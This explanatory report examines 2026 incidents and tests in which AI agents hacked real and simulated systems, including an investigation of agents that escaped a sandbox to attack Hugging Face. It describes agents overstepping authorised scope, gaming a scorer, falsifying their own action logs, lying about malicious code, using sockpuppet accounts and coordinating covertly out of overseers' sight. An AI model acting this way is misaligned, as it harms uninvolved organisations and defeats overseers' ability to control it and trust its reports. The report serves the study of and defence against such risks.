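| GTG-1002, reported November 2025 | Flaws in exposed services, stolen credentials | Yes | A Chinese group chose the targets | Intrusions at a few of about 30 targets |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Faulty signature check | Yes | Unnamed attackers with suspected links to China | 85 accounts taken over, more than 2,500 personnel files copied |
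| European Commission, Britain and Canada, October–November 2026 | Unspecified | Presumably | Unnamed attackers | Services offline, possible data theft unclear |
| *Nobody asked for the attack* | | | | |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Unspecified, reached through a misconfigured test | Yes, against simulated targets | Anthropic set the exercise | Unauthorised access, malicious package on 15 systems |
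| Meta | Unspecified | Unclear | Meta was running an evaluation | Access to outside networks |
| Google | One guessed password, two exposed credentials | Unclear | No order to attack real systems | Access to three systems |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Unspecified | No | The agent, while looking for a statistic | Non-public files read, no personal data |
| Library and Archives Canada, May–June 2026 | Attempted SQL injection and cross-site scripting | No | The agent, apparently while looking for divorce records | None found |
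| US Department of Education, June 2026 | Attempted SQL injection | No | Agents, apparently while answering a benchmark question | None found |
| DseWiki, May–June 2026 | Web request that gave write access | Unclear | The agents | More than 15,000 edits |
| Wikimedia, disclosed October 2026 | Unauthorised edits, failed break-in | Unclear | The agents | Possible contribution to an outage |

People who set out to steal were behind the worst documented thefts in the table. Agents that nobody had told to attack mostly did little damage. That may be because they were looking for a statistic or a test answer and stopped once they had it, but Hugging Face's losses show that an agent can do a lot of damage while pursuing a small goal.

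### What controlled tests found

Investigators of an incident on the open internet often have to guess what the agent's instructions were, whereas researchers running an experiment know because they wrote them. In one such experiment, published in March 2026 as *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, Irregular built a working network for an invented company called MegaCorp and gave agents routine jobs such as researching documents and maintaining backups. The agents ran on models that anyone can buy, and their instructions did not mention security.

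In one scenario, a user asked when MegaCorp's chief executive would step down, a date that appeared only in a restricted report. The agent searching for it was refused access and said so, but a second agent supervising it told it to keep trying. The searching agent then read the source code of the company's wiki, found a secret key that a programmer had left there, and used it to pose as an administrator and fetch the report. The weakness was an exposed credential, much like the key at Larchfield.

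The second scenario did involve an attacker, who asked the backup agent to download malware as if it were an ordinary file. The server's antivirus program blocked the download. The agent often gave up, but in one case it disabled the program and completed the download.

Irregular stresses that its prompts followed common practice, but they were fairly pushy. The agent in charge had orders to find creative ways around obstacles, along with the instruction "Do not take no for an answer!" An employee with those orders might also cut corners, but few would forge an administrator's login to look up a date, as an agent did here. Irregular says these behaviors occurred in some runs, so its tests show that ordinary instructions can lead to hacking, but not how often.

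In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every model it tested in its hacking exercises had at times tried something out of scope or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, their answers often did not acknowledge it.

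A week later AISI had an incident of its own. It was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks, and had run seven models 122 times in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July the security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

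In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against comparing the models by these totals, because one agent took most of the actions during one long effort. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, but AISI's report does not establish that the two models faced matching conditions.

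The long effort was a 34-hour supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will download and trust. The agent searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found an open-source project that happened to have a matching name but had nothing to do with AISI. It offered the project's developers a change that combined a real bug fix with hidden malicious code. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The project's maintainer rejected the change anyway. AISI found no evidence of real harm, although the agent briefly gained access to an isolated environment where a recipient who was suspicious of the code had run some of it, according to Willison.

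AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed which networks were in scope but did not explain how agents could use the internet. Willison found it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. That access explains well how the agents reached real people, but it is a weaker explanation for their lying, which AISI says was more severe than it had expected. Agents also sometimes broke the rules even when their prompt was correct. Mythos 5 did hold back at times. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* notes that the model stopped itself from attacking PyPI, the main public store of Python software.

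In September AISI published a test of the same behaviour in a simulation. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, received a hacking exercise and a summary of earlier failed attempts. In the runs that went wrong, it picked a piece of outside software, wrote malicious code for it and invented several people to submit and praise the code. It sent in harmless contributions first to win the trust of a simulated reviewer.

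Such attacks succeeded in 29.2% of Astra's runs and 6.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The older GPT-5.5 never completed one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The filters were off here too, and Astra may have behaved differently when it noticed signs of a simulation.

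OpenAI got a different result from its own test, which it built after the Hugging Face intrusion to measure whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also says that Astra is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to get around controls in browsing and office work. The OpenAI and AISI results can both be right, because OpenAI designed its test around a failure it already knew about, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of shortcut while still taking another. For someone deciding how far to trust Astra, the AISI result matters more because it shows that the problem can return in a different setting.

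### Cases that may be missing

Nearly all of these cases come from disclosures. An AI company can search complete records of what its agents did, as Anthropic did with its 141,006 runs, but a criminal group will not publish its logs. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often criminals use agents, or how well that works. Many also come from tests in which safeguards had been removed or agents had internet access by mistake, so their rates don't apply to ordinary products.

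The unrequested cases are not fully independent either. The activity on DseWiki, at the Canadian archive, at the Department of Education and in the Medicare portal all happened in May and June 2026, when OpenAI's sandboxed agents were finding ways onto the internet. If Transluce's suspicion about OpenAI is right, a few training runs at one company could account for much of the list.

Conspicuous attacks are more likely to be discovered. Anyone who looks through a website's logs can recognise an SQL injection, and 200,000 requests in a day are hard to overlook. AISI began its investigation only because the agent used Tor. An agent that entered through an unknown flaw without attracting attention might never appear in a table like the one above. Some simple attacks may be missing too, because an agent that logs in with a leaked password can look like the account's owner. Agents can also alter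 the evidence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the agent in AISI's incident edited its own public traces. Investigators could still reconstruct what had happened because other records existed.

So agents can do more than the simple methods used in most of these cases. AISI tested their limits more directly in *Zero Energy*, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published in December. The models had permission to hack this time. They started with access to the network but no login details, and had to recover the password data of an administrator in the research division. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours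 and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

To get through, the models ran experiments, built their own tools and devised techniques that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. But nobody was defending the network, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it ran poorly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

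## Why do many security specialists call the attacks conventional?

Nearly all the specialists who call the attacks conventional mean that the methods are familiar and that familiar defences still work against them, not that nothing important has changed. Michael Morgenstern and Alan Woodward saw nothing wholly new in the methods, but Morgenstern thought the scale stood out, and Woodward thought the agent's persistence did. The SANS Internet Storm Center diary that calls the techniques mundane describes the novelty as "the speed and autonomy of the operator". Jack Cable found the hacks he had studied rudimentary, but he told Sabin that companies will need to watch their agents closely for unexpected behaviour.

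These specialists already agree that something important has changed, so showing this would not refute them. They make the weaker claim that the attacks are conventional, and they base it on the methods the agents used, the existing defences against those methods, and official forecasts that AI would mostly improve old attacks.

### Were the methods familiar?

Cable and the SANS diary reached similar conclusions from different cases. Cable was talking about agents' activity on government websites, where many agents only used public databases. The diary is about the Hugging Face intrusion and calls the combination of exposed credentials and zero-days "a chain any of us would recognize". It draws on the two companies' first announcements, but all the weaknesses identified in the fuller accounts that followed also belong to familiar classes.

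However, almost any intrusion looks familiar once somebody breaks it into steps. Elastic sorted this one into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and called the path "familiar". Nearly every attack fits those categories, so a good fit is weak evidence that an attack was ordinary. For example, the category "Exploit Public-Facing Application" covers a break-in through any program that outsiders can reach, even if the attacker used a kind of flaw that nobody had ever seen. All three intrusions at Larchfield would also have much the same entries in the catalogue, including the one that began with a question about the price of a filling.

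A figure from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has the same limitation. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote access service. The figure shows where attacks start, but not whether anyone could have fixed the flaws in advance. The agents entered Hugging Face by uploading a dataset, which would count as an attack through a public-facing application even though they used flaws that Hugging Face did not know about.

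The argument from technique is stronger when it is about classes of weakness, which are much narrower than these headings. New classes do appear, and specialists can recognise them. A recent example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, hoping the model will follow them. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a group called TeamPCP that tampered with the descriptions of software packages so that AI assistants would recommend malicious ones. Unlike those assistants, which were targets, the agents in the 2026 incidents carried out the attacks, and the published accounts of how they got in describe nothing comparably new.

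The incidents may understate what agents can do, though. The SANS diary based its calm assessment partly on benchmark results in which the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20 per cent of exploitation tasks. GPT-6 Astra's success in AISI's *Zero Energy* network shows that those results soon became outdated. The techniques it devised there may still belong to known classes. But if agents can devise such techniques when they have to, they may have used simple methods in most of the incidents more because the targets were poorly defended than because they could do no better.

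### Would ordinary defences have worked?

According to Sabin's article, closing exposed services, replacing leaked credentials, patching known vulnerabilities and limiting access "still make many of these attacks harder". This is a weaker claim than that they would have stopped the attacks, and some would have helped more than others.

Replacing leaked credentials would have closed two of the routes that Google's Gemini took, disabled the 14 Hugging Face tokens that OpenAI's agents found, and stopped the espionage group from using its old keys to Greek officials' mail.

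The NCSC gave similar advice in November 2026 about ARTEX and other free tools that use a group of agents to probe a network for weaknesses. Programmers built these tools for legitimate security testing, but attackers quickly adopted them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the agency thinks the tools mostly exploit easy openings, such as default or leaked passwords and misconfigured systems. Its eight-point plan begins with finding out which of an organisation's systems are exposed to the internet. Some of the other points, such as limiting how many requests an account can make and planting decoys that use up an agent's limited number of attempts, are aimed at automated attackers. Defenders were already using all of these measures before AI agents existed, but an organisation worried only about human intruders might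 not have made them a priority.

Patching would have done much less, because no fixes yet existed for the zero-days used to escape OpenAI's sandbox and break into Hugging Face. Patching would also do little against ARTEX and similar tools. According to the NCSC, as reported in UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers are not using known vulnerabilities that organisations have left unpatched.

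Patching still matters for attacks in general. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* lists known vulnerabilities among the weaknesses behind most successful attacks. SlashGear describes exploit_agent, a system Google discovered that compared code from before and after an update to look for flaws, then built attacks and launched them without anyone's approval. If the update had repaired the flaw, an organisation that installed it promptly would probably have been safe. But organisations may struggle to keep up. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has warned of a "patch wave" as AI uncovers flaws that have accumulated in software over decades.

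Even when defenders can't patch a flaw because they don't know about it, they can limit what an intruder reaches through it. For newly discovered vulnerabilities, New Zealand's NCSC recommends controls that detect and contain malicious activity across the network. The SANS diary recommends short-lived credentials, minimal permissions, and test environments with no path to live credentials or the open internet. Permissions blocked some of the agents' moves at Hugging Face, which supports this advice, although nobody can know whether the agents would also have got around tighter ones.

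Elastic bases its argument on dozens of its existing detection rules. A program that opens datasets has little reason to start a command shell or search for passwords, so a rule can raise an alert when it does either. Such a rule can catch an AI attacker without identifying it as AI.

But the exercise doesn't show that the rules would have caught this attacker. Elastic chose them after the intrusion and worked from public reports rather than Hugging Face's own records. It also used mock data to replay the intrusion through Attack Discovery, its product for linking related alerts with language models. Elastic says it does not claim to cover every variation the agents tried. Some of the rules watch specifically for suspicious behaviour by AI tools, so those rules are hardly traditional defences.

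A better test would run the rules on complete records from those days, including ordinary traffic, and count false alarms as well as correct detections. Even if the rules did well, someone would still have to act on the alerts, which Hugging Face was slow to do.

Many organisations also lack defences that would work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, NCSC head Richard Horne complains that organisations keep obsolete systems for one more year, grant access because it is convenient, and never set up monitoring. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell, who has worked in the field for over 20 years, told ITPro that he finds it frustrating to still be talking about default passwords.

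The advice is still sound, because a company that cancels its old keys is safer even if other companies do nothing. But calling the attacks "conventional" should not reassure anyone. If organisations have neglected the same precautions for decades, an attacker who depends on that neglect can expect to keep succeeding.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that defenders must avoid breaking the systems they protect, so they can't use agents as freely as attackers do. He calls this "an inconvenient truth" because it suggests that AI attacks will grow while automated defence struggles to keep up. He therefore concludes that organisations must also keep improving their security in traditional ways.

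### Did the official forecasts hold up?

Specialists who argue from precedent see AI as one more step in a long history of better hacking tools, and one that officials expected. In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. Its more detailed assessment of May 2025, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, uses the British government's fixed terms for probability, in which "highly likely" means a chance of roughly 80 to 90 per cent and "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent.

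| Forecast to 2027, made in May 2025 | Stated likelihood | Evidence from 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves existing methods rather than creating new routes of attack | Highly likely | Agents used familiar classes of weakness | Correct |
| AI helps skilled attackers find and exploit zero-days | Highly likely | OpenAI's agents found several, and Google disrupted a campaign that used an AI-developed exploit | Correct |
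| Criminals get around the safeguards on AI models and testing tools and offer the results as a service | Highly likely | Attackers adopted free tools such as ARTEX, often with open models or illegally resold access | Largely correct |
| Somebody develops fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish | Unlikely | OpenAI's agents carried one out without orders | Too cautious |

The Google case in the second row comes from Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*, which calls it the first campaign of its kind.

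The last row matters most to this dispute. The NCSC wrote that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop", but the Hugging Face intrusion showed that models could carry out such an attack without a skilled person guiding them. The NCSC's statement can fairly be read as applying to hostile groups, whereas the intrusion was an accident during a test with reduced refusals.

The evidence from criminals is more mixed. Google's threat researchers described a group that planned, built and ran a campaign to steal passwords and keys in under six hours, using a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents managed the scanning and fixed problems as they arose. ITPro reports that the group stole thousands of credentials. But a person set the goal and supplied the instructions, and mass password theft is not necessarily an "advanced" attack in the NCSC's sense.

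Events with a 25 to 35 per cent chance happen fairly often, so one miss doesn't discredit the forecast. The assessment also warned that "technical surprise is likely". So far it has been right about methods and too cautious about autonomy, which fits the SANS diary's description of the July intrusion. This record therefore supports the weaker claim and counts against the strong one.

The NCSC predicted in 2025 that AI would mostly improve existing methods, and in 2026 it has been one of the main organisations saying that this happened, so its forecast is not fully independent evidence. The public accounts from Hugging Face and OpenAI matter more because they describe the individual weaknesses, which lets outsiders judge whether these are of familiar types.

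The NCSC's warnings about AI have grown stronger, but it still says the methods of attack aren't new. In an April 2026 interview, reported in Manthorpe's *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026), Horne said that new models were "not finding new attacks" and that he did not consider AI a national security threat at present. In November he warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents but repeated that AI had not invented new ways to attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

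The agency also doubts that existing defences will be enough. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports the agency's position that existing tools and standards have proved effective against both conventional and AI-powered attacks. Yet in a post about Cyber Shield, a planned national system of automated defence, the NCSC wrote that AI-aided attackers have "the potential to overwhelm traditional defenses", The Record reports. The two statements are consistent if the tools work for organisations that use them properly but too few do, or if the tools work until there are too many attacks. The second possibility would seriously weaken the view that the attacks are conventional, because good basic security would then no longer be enough.

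People also worried about automated hacking in the 2000s, when easy-to-use tools such as Metasploit became widely available, according to a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London. The commentary argues that automation often does the most damage before defenders adapt. The comparison with AI agents only partly holds, because a person chose the target and decided when to run Metasploit, while OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face themselves.

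### Who benefits from each view?

Security companies can profit from describing the attacks as either conventional or new. Elastic calls the intrusion conventional and recommends rules that it sells. It also says that attacks by agents will produce far more alerts, and recommends its own AI product for sorting them. Morgenstern is a consultant, and Cable's company sells security products. The SANS diary points out that a frightening incident may also benefit AI companies by advertising a powerful model.

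Other companies have an interest in saying that everything has changed. SC Media's *Architecture will decide who wins the agentic arms race*, an industry commentary, argues that businesses need to replace their separate security tools with a unified system. Rik Ferguson of Forescout, which sells security software, promotes the slogan "Assume Autonomy" and says, perhaps rightly, that autonomous attacks change "the defensive equation".

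Statements that don't help the speaker's sales deserve more weight. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Ferguson concedes that AI cannot compensate for unpatched systems or for owners not knowing what is connected to their networks. According to the SC Media commentary, using AI models takes time and money, so attackers still have to choose their targets. Elastic says it cannot promise that its rules would catch an AI agent designed to evade them.

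## Why do others see an alien attacker?

Writers called AI alien well before any agent broke into a company. Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has probably done the most to popularize the word "alien" for AI. The Economist published an essay by him on 28 April 2023, according to Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*. Bownds (2023) reproduces a passage that includes the line "We have just encountered an alien intelligence, here on Earth". Harari was worried about culture at the time, and thought people might end up living among illusions produced by machines.

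Harari has since used the word "alien" in several senses. In September 2023, Fortune (2023) reports, he stressed that AI can make decisions by itself, whereas a person had to decide to bomb Hiroshima. According to CleanTechnica (2024), his 2024 book *Nexus* calls AI alien because it can operate apart from human input and control. In *How to safeguard your mind in the age of junk information*, he says it is alien because people can't predict its ideas and strategies. In a conversation published in November 2026, he also said he feared that AI will build financial and political systems that nobody understands. He compared people in that position to cows, whose lives depend on bond markets they know nothing about (*Distrugerea omenirii de către AI*).

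These remarks are all about AI in general, as is Sam Altman's description of GPT-4 as an alien intelligence, which SmarterX traces to a 2023 article in The Atlantic. The phrase "alien intellect" has no clear author in the debate over the 2026 incidents. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, said something similar when he compared OpenAI's agents to an alien species. He based the comparison on OpenAI's report and on an outside investigation of what the agents had written to one another.

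### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, carried out that investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board. Each transcript records one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked.

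OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but late on 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages in Artifactory, the package service that all the agents shared, and asked the others for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used this channel. About 95% of the attacking agents ran the research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

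### A check that did not exist

ExploitGym requires an agent to use one specified flaw and to bring back a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking the program. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer did neither, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

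The agents were like a student who has the right answer to an unsolvable exam question but expects the examiner to ask for the working. Such a student might want the marking scheme more than the answer. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have more than one reason for joining.

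| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 of the agents went to Hugging Face mainly for information about the scorer, and roughly 30 mainly for solutions or other agents' records, which complicates the common explanation that they went to steal answers. But these categories overlap, because an agent might want the record of a successful run to see how the scorer had treated it. An AI model also sorted the agents into these categories, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.

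### How the agents organised themselves

One agent with an unusually large budget took charge of much of the cheating. It sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed its work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received assignments that led back to it. Other agents took over as coordinators once the attack on Hugging Face began.

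The agents also developed rules. They recorded who was responsible for a job, asked one another to hold off, and gave others a chance to veto a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, so that readers could check who had sent them. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages.

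These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. Another found its work overwritten despite its request to hold off and, in the investigators' paraphrase, suspected a "reckless or malign" colleague.

Some agents ran experiments that could end their own runs. They might arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had finished, or try to crash the program they were supposed to attack to see whether an easier version would replace it. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed the volunteer to keep its word, arguing that it had no chance of passing anyway and that the result would help hundreds. The volunteer wrote "gut says don't throw away" the budget it still had, but then apparently gave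 in.

Such agents often believed they had little to lose, because they had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did. One agent with a very large budget left decided to give up its run because "Our own utility maybe already near zero." The agent that first proposed leaving something behind to report on the scorer withdrew from its own experiment minutes before submitting its answer, because it thought the risk to its task was too high. Some agents did help others in ways that really hurt themselves, but most of the evidence is also consistent with agents giving away something they thought was nearly worthless.

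Many agents recognised that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few held back. Wijk and colleagues describe one that called the activity malicious and refused to join. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and a fellow agent vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a real person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human about what others were doing, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

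In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent also tampered with the record of what it did, making it wrong in at least one place. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. In their written reasoning about the tampering, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer and rarely mentioned hiding anything from people. But a person investigating the incident would read the same records, and the three investigators could not rule out better-hidden changes.

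### How far to trust the findings

OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week of that period. This left out the training runs in May and most of June, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain much of what happened on the board, but the investigators could not pursue it.

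OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' account, but they say they marked any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by the conclusions.

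OpenAI also limited them to thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published lines are paraphrases. Patel includes one of these paraphrases, in which an agent calls its own help altruistic, among what he calls the agents' "diary entries". The agent's actual words may have been less striking.

The largest problem is that the investigators gave most of the transcript analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They did so because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. They caught the model making mistakes and often taking the side of the agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have made the agents look more impressive, better coordinated or less deceptive than they were. They did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

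The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because they come largely from the board itself and the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. The motives are less certain, because they depend on one model's interpretation of another model's reasoning.

### Civilisations, or a badly designed test?

Cotra later wrote that she began the investigation with a fundamentally wrong idea of what had happened. She had expected a handful of agents, perhaps ones that OpenAI had set up to work together, and thought that reports of agents leaving notes might be a misunderstanding. She had also assumed that the agents wanted the answer keys. She was surprised by their willingness to risk their own runs and by their efforts to falsify records, which the team discovered only on its second-to-last day.

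Other people found the details just as strange. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranks the episode among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI. Patel quotes Cotra as writing that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She later explained that she expected agents to be able, within six months, to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which might eventually lead to a takeover. This is her personal judgement, and the investigation did not measure how far away a takeover is.

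Patel describes three "civilizations" of agents. The first developed during training in May and ended in early July, when OpenAI replaced Artifactory and erased the message board. He says the company's incident responders had not realised that agents had turned Artifactory into a communication network. The second attacked Hugging Face. The third ran on a newer model, found the message board the second had left behind, and broke into OpenAI's own systems. He nicknames two of the leading agents after Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great.

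The name suggests more continuity than there was. The agents of 8 July had to discover messaging again, because nothing on the old board had survived. Most of the second group's activity lasted about three days, until many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once in the early hours of 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control shut them down. Patel's description fits the third group better, because the investigators found that later arrivals had learned from earlier ones to sign messages.

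Some readers complained that Patel had made programs sound like people. He replied that the programs' behaviour makes no sense without words such as "intention" and "collaboration", and that he would call an alien species that behaved this way a civilisation without hesitation. This is a reasonable defence of his vocabulary, but it weakens the comparison with aliens. If human ideas such as leadership, loyalty and cheating explain what the agents did, their behaviour was less foreign than the word "alien" implies.

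Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, objects to the vocabulary. In a commentary published by the university, she explains that developers train agents by trial and error, using a formula that rewards some actions and penalises others. If the formula fails to detect a bad action that raises the score, the agent learns to take it. She blames poor scoring and an insecure sandbox, not malice. In her view, talk of civilisations protects OpenAI from scrutiny of its technical blunders and even earns it admiration.

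Her explanation accounts well for a general tendency to cheat, but less well for the form the cheating took in July. The agents could already have passed the test. They broke into Hugging Face to satisfy a stricter scorer that existed only in their reasoning, not to raise their score undetected. Her point about blame is stronger. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and a shared service that let them talk to each other, and both were mistakes whether or not we think of the agents as a civilisation.

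Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) gives a different reason for caution. A model works through mathematics but communicates in English, so a message board full of its output looks "eerily like a bunch of people speaking to each other". The article attributes the appeal of Patel's story to the fact that readers could understand it. Yet many of the messages were strings of abbreviations and code names that the investigators needed a lot of context to decipher. The most human-sounding lines come mostly from the agents' reasoning, either quoted or paraphrased.

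The agents' English also comes from people. Replying to Harari in 2023, Econlib doubted that a machine would ever say "I think, therefore I am" except by plagiarising Descartes. Similarly, an agent that writes about its gut has no gut and learned the expression from people. Its methods come from people too, who devised cryptographic signatures, vetoes and every class of weakness that the agents used, and wrote about them at length. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* argues that "the same signals catch human and AI intruders", as one would expect if agents use human methods. Sophos sells tools that look for those signals, so it has an interest in making this claim.

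A group can combine familiar methods in an unfamiliar way, so none of this shows that the result must be ordinary. Whether the agents did so depends on what "alien" means, because people use the word for unusual aims, unusual reasoning, and behaviour nobody can predict.

### Were the agents' aims unusual?

The agents' behaviour was mostly familiar. They tried to pass a test without getting caught cheating, as students sometimes do. People also go to great lengths to get around checks that turn out not to exist.

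The lengths the agents went to are less familiar. Few people would commit a serious crime against an uninvolved company rather than fail a test, partly because they would fear prison. The agents often thought about getting past automated checks but seldom wrote about the risk that a person might catch them. They differed from people more in what they weighed against their goal than in the goal itself, so the incident gives little support to the idea that such an attacker wants something a human could not understand.

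Of the agents' aims, helping other agents is the best candidate for an unusual one, since it wasn't part of the task. Yet only 21 of the 100 agents sampled gave it as a reason for joining the attack, while 97 said they wanted to know about the scorer. OpenAI's training may also have directly encouraged collaboration. People, too, help strangers who share their problem, often to their own disadvantage, and Cotra thought the agents pressed one another to make sacrifices in a very human way.

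### Did the agents reason unlike people?

A single agent's reasoning is usually easy to follow. The agent estimates risks, worries about wasting its remaining budget, looks for precedents, and makes excuses. One agent justified continuing the attack much as an employee might, by arguing that its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it".

Oddly, though, the agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made little effort to hide their written reasoning, where they openly discussed the cheating. A scorer with access to the whole transcript could have read both. A human cheat would be unlikely to falsify a record and leave a written confession beside it. It is also uncertain how closely the written reasoning matches the computation behind the model's decisions, so readable text is only partial evidence of human-like thinking.

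Reuben Koh's claim that he can spot agents because no human would act that way suggests an alien attacker, but the difference may be in the agents' pace rather than their reasoning. The Business Times, which reported the claim in February, contrasts such attacks with human ones that unfold slowly and carefully over days or weeks.

The strongest argument that the attacker was unlike people is how the agents behaved as a group. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, over 90% quickly joined in, often without considering whether it would help with their own tasks. Human hackers have organised on messageboards, and large crowds have joined simple attacks on websites, but it is hard to think of a case in which 700 people who had never met divided up a skilled intrusion within a day, with no pay or shared cause and without anyone telling the authorities.

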